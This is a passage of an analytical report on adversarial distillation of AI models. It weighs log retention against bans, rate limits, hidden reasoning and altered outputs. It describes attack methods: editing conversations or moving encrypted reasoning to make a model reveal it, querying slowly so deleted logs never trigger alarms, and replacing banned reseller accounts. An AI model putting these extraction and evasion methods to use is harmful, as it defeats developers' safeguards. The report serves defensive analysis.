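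Storing one average embedding for each account per day would be safer, because an intruder would find it very hard to recover any single request from an average of 400. Khilar's best detector already works from a summary of each account's topics, so customers' systems could in principle send the developer these summaries without sending the text. But a summary of topics would not show the repeated spelling mistake or odd instruction that links one distiller's accounts.

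Written summaries can preserve more of what a reviewer needs. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* lists hierarchical summarisation among Anthropic's monitoring methods. A model summarises each exchange, then summarises groups of those summaries to find patterns that no single exchange would show. For a distiller, a summary might read "9,000 programming exercises, each with a request for a grade and an explanation". For the bank, it might read "asked for a valuation of a company that a client plans to buy", which would reveal the planned purchase. The developer could protect the bank by keeping only summaries of topics that at least ten customers share, but this would also hide a distillation campaign run through a single customer.

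## How far log retention reduces distillation

A developer can reduce distillation by noticing a campaign, stopping it, deterring the next one, or making the harvested answers less useful for training. Stored content helps far more with some of these than with others.

Log retention probably helps most with detecting distillation. CNAS points out that resellers can replace a customer's identity, network address and activity pattern with their own, but can't disguise the prompts, which have to reach the model. A live classifier also scans the prompts, so a log helps further only if the developer needs to compare requests from different days or search for a pattern it has just discovered. The campaign that OpenAI stopped on 28 July 2026 may have been such a case, since each user sent only about four prompts during the peak. The campaign began on 1 July, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*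 (2026), an article on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, so a 30-day log would have covered all of it.

A developer stops a distillation campaign by banning its accounts, which requires only the account identifiers. Before the ban, the logged content helps the developer decide which accounts belong to the campaign and clear honest customers.

There is little sign that logs have deterred anyone. Anthropic publicly named DeepSeek and Moonshot as distillers in February 2026, and by its own count both ran much larger campaigns that summer. Better tracing may explain part of the increase, but if the attributions are right, naming the companies did not stop them. Government penalties might deter more, and stored prompts could serve as evidence for them. OpenAI supports legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign distillers. However, CNAS notes that under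 current export rules, blacklisting a reseller may not stop US companies from answering its API requests.

A developer can make harvested data less useful without logs, by changing or withholding part of the answer before the customer receives it. Both companies' best published results come from this kind of defence.

### Anthropic's results of October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic reported what it called "early evidence" that new defences had reduced the data distillers harvest from Claude. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is 10 to 100 times lower than before. Nihon Jiji Shimbun adds that the figure is for Anthropic's own platform, which would leave out Claude on services such as Amazon Bedrock. Because the figure counts only reasoning tokens,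 the number of ordinary answers, programs and grades that distillers collect may have fallen by much less.

Any such estimate also depends on recognising the distillers. If they used to extract 100 million tokens a day and Anthropic now counts 5 million, it will report a fall of 95%. But if they extract another 20 million through accounts that Anthropic no longer recognises as theirs, the real fall is 75%.

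The main change restricts what customers can do with Claude's encrypted reasoning, which their software sends back with later requests so that Claude can continue its work. A distiller could alter the conversation around this reasoning and try repeatedly to make Claude write it out. 许 reports that with Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts opened after 31 August can't edit the earlier conversation. Older models also can't read newer models' reasoning, so a distiller can't take it to a model with weaker safeguards. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning, which stops one reseller's account from collecting it for another to decode.

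Anthropic combined these restrictions with bans, tighter usage limits, charges for blocked requests and its two-stage classifier, which now protects most of its main commercial models. The editing rule seems to exempt accounts opened before September, so resellers may start paying more for old accounts.

Anthropic also measured how much distillers gain from the reasoning. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes the outputs less useful for training, but the student can still solve most of the problems, so a 99% fall in extracted reasoning does not necessarily reduce what the student learns by 99%.

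The defences cost Anthropic what it called meaningful revenue, because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 each. At that rate, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, so the amount Anthropic turned away is plausible.

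Anthropic acknowledged that distillers could switch to less protected models if other companies didn't build similar defences. Some of the fall it measured may therefore reflect distillers moving to other companies' models.

### OpenAI's results of November 2026

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports an internal test in which six AI models tried to extract protected reasoning from other models. The attacking models adapted their methods to the replies they received and used only information that an outside customer could see. Their average success rate at extracting the reasoning behind earlier answers was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra, with the safeguards it had at its September launch, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

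If each success yields one piece of reasoning, a distiller who wants 1,000 pieces would need about 1,850 attempts at the old rate and 500,000 at the new one. Real distillers might do better than the average, because they can search for a technique that works and reuse it, as one lab did with Claude.

OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards between the two measurements, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. It trained its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract reasoning, using attacks that had worked before. Classifiers check the customer's request and the model's output. The API also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. O'Shei explains that if a customer edits an earlier message, the API discards all the reasoning that came after it. This blocks the method distillers used in July, when they moved encrypted reasoning into a different conversation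 and had the model write it out.

OpenAI also tested whether full reasoning makes a better teacher. It had an Astra-class model do programming and defensive security work, then trained two copies of the same student, one on the full reasoning and one on the summaries that customers can see. Both copies then received some reinforcement learning. These were their scores on two tests of cyber ability when they could use the most tokens for reasoning, about 520,000:

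| Training material | ExploitBench | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 1.5% |
| Full reasoning, before reinforcement learning | 20.3% | 13.3% |
| Summaries, after reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| Full reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 36.0% | 38.4% |

Training on full reasoning helped in every row, but the margin varied. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning narrowed the gap from 11.8 points to 7.8, so a distiller with enough computing power could make up part of the performance lost when OpenAI withheld the full reasoning. When the students were limited to about 16,000 tokens, however, the one trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, with 18.0% against 13.6%.

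### How much of the credit belongs to logs

OpenAI's 0.2% result came from a test of whether an attacker could obtain the model's reasoning during the exchange, before anyone could have searched a log for it, so stored logs did not directly contribute to the result. OpenAI also achieved it while still offering zero data retention (ZDR).

Logs may have helped indirectly, because OpenAI needed examples of successful attacks to train its models. Some of these may have come from customer traffic and others from OpenAI's own testers. OpenAI advises other developers to keep records of such attacks and try them again whenever they update their defences. A developer can do this by keeping the requests it has identified as attacks, without storing every customer's prompts for 30 days.

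It is harder to tell how much retention contributed to Anthropic's result, because bans, usage limits and the protection of reasoning also reduced harvesting, and investigators may have used stored prompts to decide whom to ban. The timing suggests that retention was not the main cause. The June rule affected only organisations with ZDR, so it changed little for most distillers. Their harvest first grew and then fell. Between the summer and October, Anthropic restricted the reuse of reasoning and started charging for blocked requests.

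Checks on new accounts probably don't explain much of any reduction in distillation either. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers most often used to open fraudulent accounts. The largest distillation campaigns it has reported came after that.

OpenAI also tracks whole campaigns and acts against groups of accounts. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that it took action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the number rose sharply over the summer. Tracking campaigns is the part of OpenAI's defence most likely to use stored content. However, the number of bans measures its effort better than its success, because the number would rise if OpenAI found distillers faster or if distillers replaced their accounts faster.

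### A race between harvesting and detection

While a developer is still working out that a campaign exists, the distiller keeps collecting answers. If it takes r examples a day and the developer needs d days to stop it, the distiller keeps about

r × d

examples, even if the developer then bans every account.

Two experiments from 2025 give an idea of how many examples can be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, after which it outperformed o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on competition mathematics. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train six smaller models. The table shows how quickly the campaigns of 2026 could have reached those amounts if every request had produced a usable example:

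| Campaign | Requests per day | Time to 1,000 | Time to 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against OpenAI, at its July peak | 8,000 | 3 hours | 100 days |
| Xiaomi | 20,000 | 72 minutes | 40 days |
| Moonshot | 250,000 | 6 minutes | 3 days |
| DeepSeek | 860,000 | 2 minutes | 22 hours |
| Alibaba | 1.6 million | 1 minute | 12 hours |

If a distiller needs only 1,000 examples, the developer has almost no chance of finding the campaign in time by searching its logs. If the distiller needs 800,000, a weekly search would be fast enough against Xiaomi but not against Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. At DeepSeek's rate, a distiller would collect about 6 million examples during a week's delay.

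The two experiments were easier than what the accused companies are trying to do. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 questions from about 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. A distiller that had to collect all 59,000 candidates first would need about three days at Xiaomi's rate. The reasoning came from a Google model that displayed it openly, and the student model was already fairly good at mathematics. DeepSeek's examples came from its own R1 model, so it had the full reasoning and no safeguards to get round.

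Teaching a model to carry out long programming tasks may take many more requests. If a task takes 50 steps and each step is a separate request, the log will contain 50 exchanges for each complete example. Moonshot would then have needed 40 million requests for 800,000 examples, which would take 160 days at its average rate. A developer would have a much better chance of interrupting a campaign of that length. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that a student model's ability depends partly on the computing power available to train it, so the number of examples alone does not determine how capable it becomes.

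Interrupting a campaign helps most when the distiller uses the teacher to grade its student, because the distiller needs new grades throughout training. A lab that loses access to Claude halfway through keeps its old grades, but it has to find another grader for the student's next attempts.

For other campaigns, a developer can gain more by lowering the share of requests that yield something usable. If q is that share, the distiller gets

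q × r × d

usable examples. In OpenAI's test of reasoning extraction, q fell from 0.54 to 0.002, a 270-fold reduction. To match that by faster detection alone, a developer that used to take 30 days to stop a campaign would have to stop it in under three hours.

### Why campaigns survive bans

A ban ends a campaign only if the distiller can't get back in, and resellers quickly replace banned accounts. If a distiller harvests for d days before each ban and needs g days to resume, it is active for a fraction

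d / (d + g)

of the time. With two days of harvesting and a gap of six hours, that is 89%, so the bans cost the distiller only about a tenth of its harvest. If the developer bans each set of accounts within two hours, the same gap brings the fraction down to 25%. Detection has to be faster than replacement before bans make much difference, and a live classifier is usually quicker than a search of stored logs.

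Resellers plan for bans. CloseAI, a transfer station that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, includes "ban cost" among its operating expenses, according to CNAS. That cost can be small. If a fraudulent account costs $5 and sends 667 requests before its ban, the average in the February campaigns, it adds 0.75 cents to the cost of each request. An exchange of the length Lambert estimates would cost between 5 and 13 cents at an assumed $5 per million tokens, so bans would raise the distiller's costs by only 6% to 16%. If each account lasted only 50 requests, the extra cost would be 10 cents per request, which would double or even triple the price.

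Prosecuting resellers is slow, and they can reopen elsewhere or, as CNAS notes, under new company names. CNAS cites a lawsuit that Microsoft filed in December 2024 against a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models for making deepfake images. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

A distiller can also avoid detection by querying so slowly that old queries are deleted before they add up to an alarm. Under Khilar's rule, with the invented signal strength used earlier, an account triggers an alarm after 3,600 queries. If the developer deletes logs after 30 days, an account that sends 100 queries a day never has more than 3,000 on record and can continue indefinitely. Twenty-seven such accounts would collect 800,000 examples in about 300 days. With a 90-day log, each account would have to stay below 40 queries a day, and the distiller would need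 about 67 accounts to collect as many examples in the same time. Longer retention means that a slow distiller needs more accounts or more time, but it doesn't prevent distillation.

If a distiller collects answers slowly, the teacher model may be out of date before it finishes. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. A distiller that spread its work over 300 days would train mostly on answers from models that its competitors' customers had already stopped using. The 30-day limit therefore weakens the defence less against a lab trying to keep up with the leaders than against one that only wants a cheap, reasonably good model.

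Even early detection may come too late. Anthropic has not reported that catching MiniMax's campaign before the model's release delayed or weakened that model.

### How much distillation has helped Chinese developers

The value of these defences depends on how much distillation contributes to rival models, which is disputed. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese labs' apparently rapid advances depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled from US models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's accusations, focuses on how much distillation improves performance.

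Nobody outside the companies can directly measure how much distilled data improves a Chinese model. CNAS explains that a researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without that data. This would require the developer's original model and private training data, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

CNAS instead argues from the companies' behaviour. They are well funded, technically skilled and in fierce competition, so distilling would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it didn't help them. This is a good reason to think that distillation helps, but weak evidence of how much. At the assumed price of $5 per million tokens, all 16 million exchanges reported in February would have cost between $750,000 and $2 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions on training could sensibly pay that for a small improvement.

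CNAS also offers some evidence that distillation makes a real difference. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". The research group Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved the scores of publicly available models on particular tests. China also has fewer companies that sell expert training data, which may make its developers more dependent on answers from US models. Wang's remark is only indirect evidence, and Epoch AI's measurements were limited.

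However, CNAS overstates the volume of data. It says that even divided among three companies, the February harvest was "orders of magnitude" larger than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. By Lambert's estimate, an equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many. But the shares were unequal, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. That would be about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than in R1's fine-tuning dataset. MiniMax's share would have been 19 to 51 times the size of that dataset. Much of this text may also be repeated conversation history.

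Chinese models come closer to US models on programming tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern if programming is easier to copy, but as CNAS acknowledges, so could a decision to focus limited resources on commercially useful skills.

Distillation probably explains some but not all of Chinese developers' progress, and its importance may differ a lot between companies. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a US model's abilities, others can distil from that developer's model, so the effects of even a small amount of distillation could spread. Anthropic's logs would not record this second round of copying.

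### Retention compared with other defences

Defences can also be compared by which quantity in the race they reduce. Identity checks and rate limits reduce r, the number of requests a distiller can make each day. Retention can reduce d, the time it takes to stop a campaign. Hiding the model's reasoning and altering its outputs reduce q, the share of answers that are useful to the distiller.

| Defence | Protection | Cost | Privacy |
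|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day logs | Help to find campaigns, usually after some loss | Storage, review staff, lost customers | Store the text of all covered customers |
| Identity checks | Make new accounts harder to get | Slower sign-up, excluded customers | Reveal who customers are, but not their prompts |
| Rate limits | Force distillers to use more accounts | Obstruct honest heavy users | Need only counts |
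| Hidden reasoning | Sharply reduces the extraction of reasoning | Harder debugging, changes to software | Needs no stored prompts |
| Altered outputs | Can spoil the harvest | Wrong or weaker answers for some honest users | Depends on how the developer picks its targets |

Identity checks and rate limits work better together than separately. A limit of 200 requests a day would force a campaign of Alibaba's size to use 8,000 accounts. Those accounts would cost only $40,000 at $5 each, but $800,000 if stricter checks raised the price to $100, and the distiller would have to pay again after each round of bans. Both measures work without the text of prompts, but they don't do much against stolen API keys.

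OpenAI tightened its checks on resellers on 20 November. Its new usage policies require prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports. A company that builds a model into its own app doesn't need approval, so a distiller might disguise its reselling as an app. The policies also forbid using the models to generate training data, grade answers or filter data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf.

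Hiding the reasoning has the best published results and needs no stored prompts, but it also causes problems for honest customers. Many developers shorten old messages or tool results to save money. With OpenAI's new models, this can discard later reasoning. The model then has to work things out again, which takes more time and tokens and can make its answers worse. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation without editing it, or using its own tool to shorten it. Anthropic's restrictions also forced some developers to update their software.

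O'Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning because customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong, and a customer who can't see it may notice a problem only after the agent has deleted something important. Log retention doesn't change what the customer can see of the model, but it lets the developer see more about the customer.

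Providers can secretly give flagged accounts slightly worse answers, as US security agencies recommended in September. A distiller may train on thousands of these answers before it notices, whereas one that receives a refusal knows to change its prompt. But altering outputs carries more risk, because honest customers can't appeal against a change they don't know about. In the earlier invented example, a detector flagged 950 distillers and 9,990 honest accounts, so weakening the answers to all of them would harm more than ten honest customers for every distiller.

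Anthropic initially used hidden changes on Claude Fable 5 to guard against a problem related to distillation, the use of the model to develop competing AI. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that users would not see these safeguards but would see those against distillation. The hidden methods included rewriting the customer's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings.

Stored content is most useful against distillation that doesn't need the model's reasoning. A lab that asks Claude to grade its student model's work receives a score, and a lab that collects finished programs receives the same output as an ordinary customer. Hiding the reasoning stops neither, and altering the answers would require the developer to know whom to target. If better protection of reasoning pushes distillers towards these methods, developers will depend more on finding repeated patterns across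 requests, though that doesn't always require the full text.
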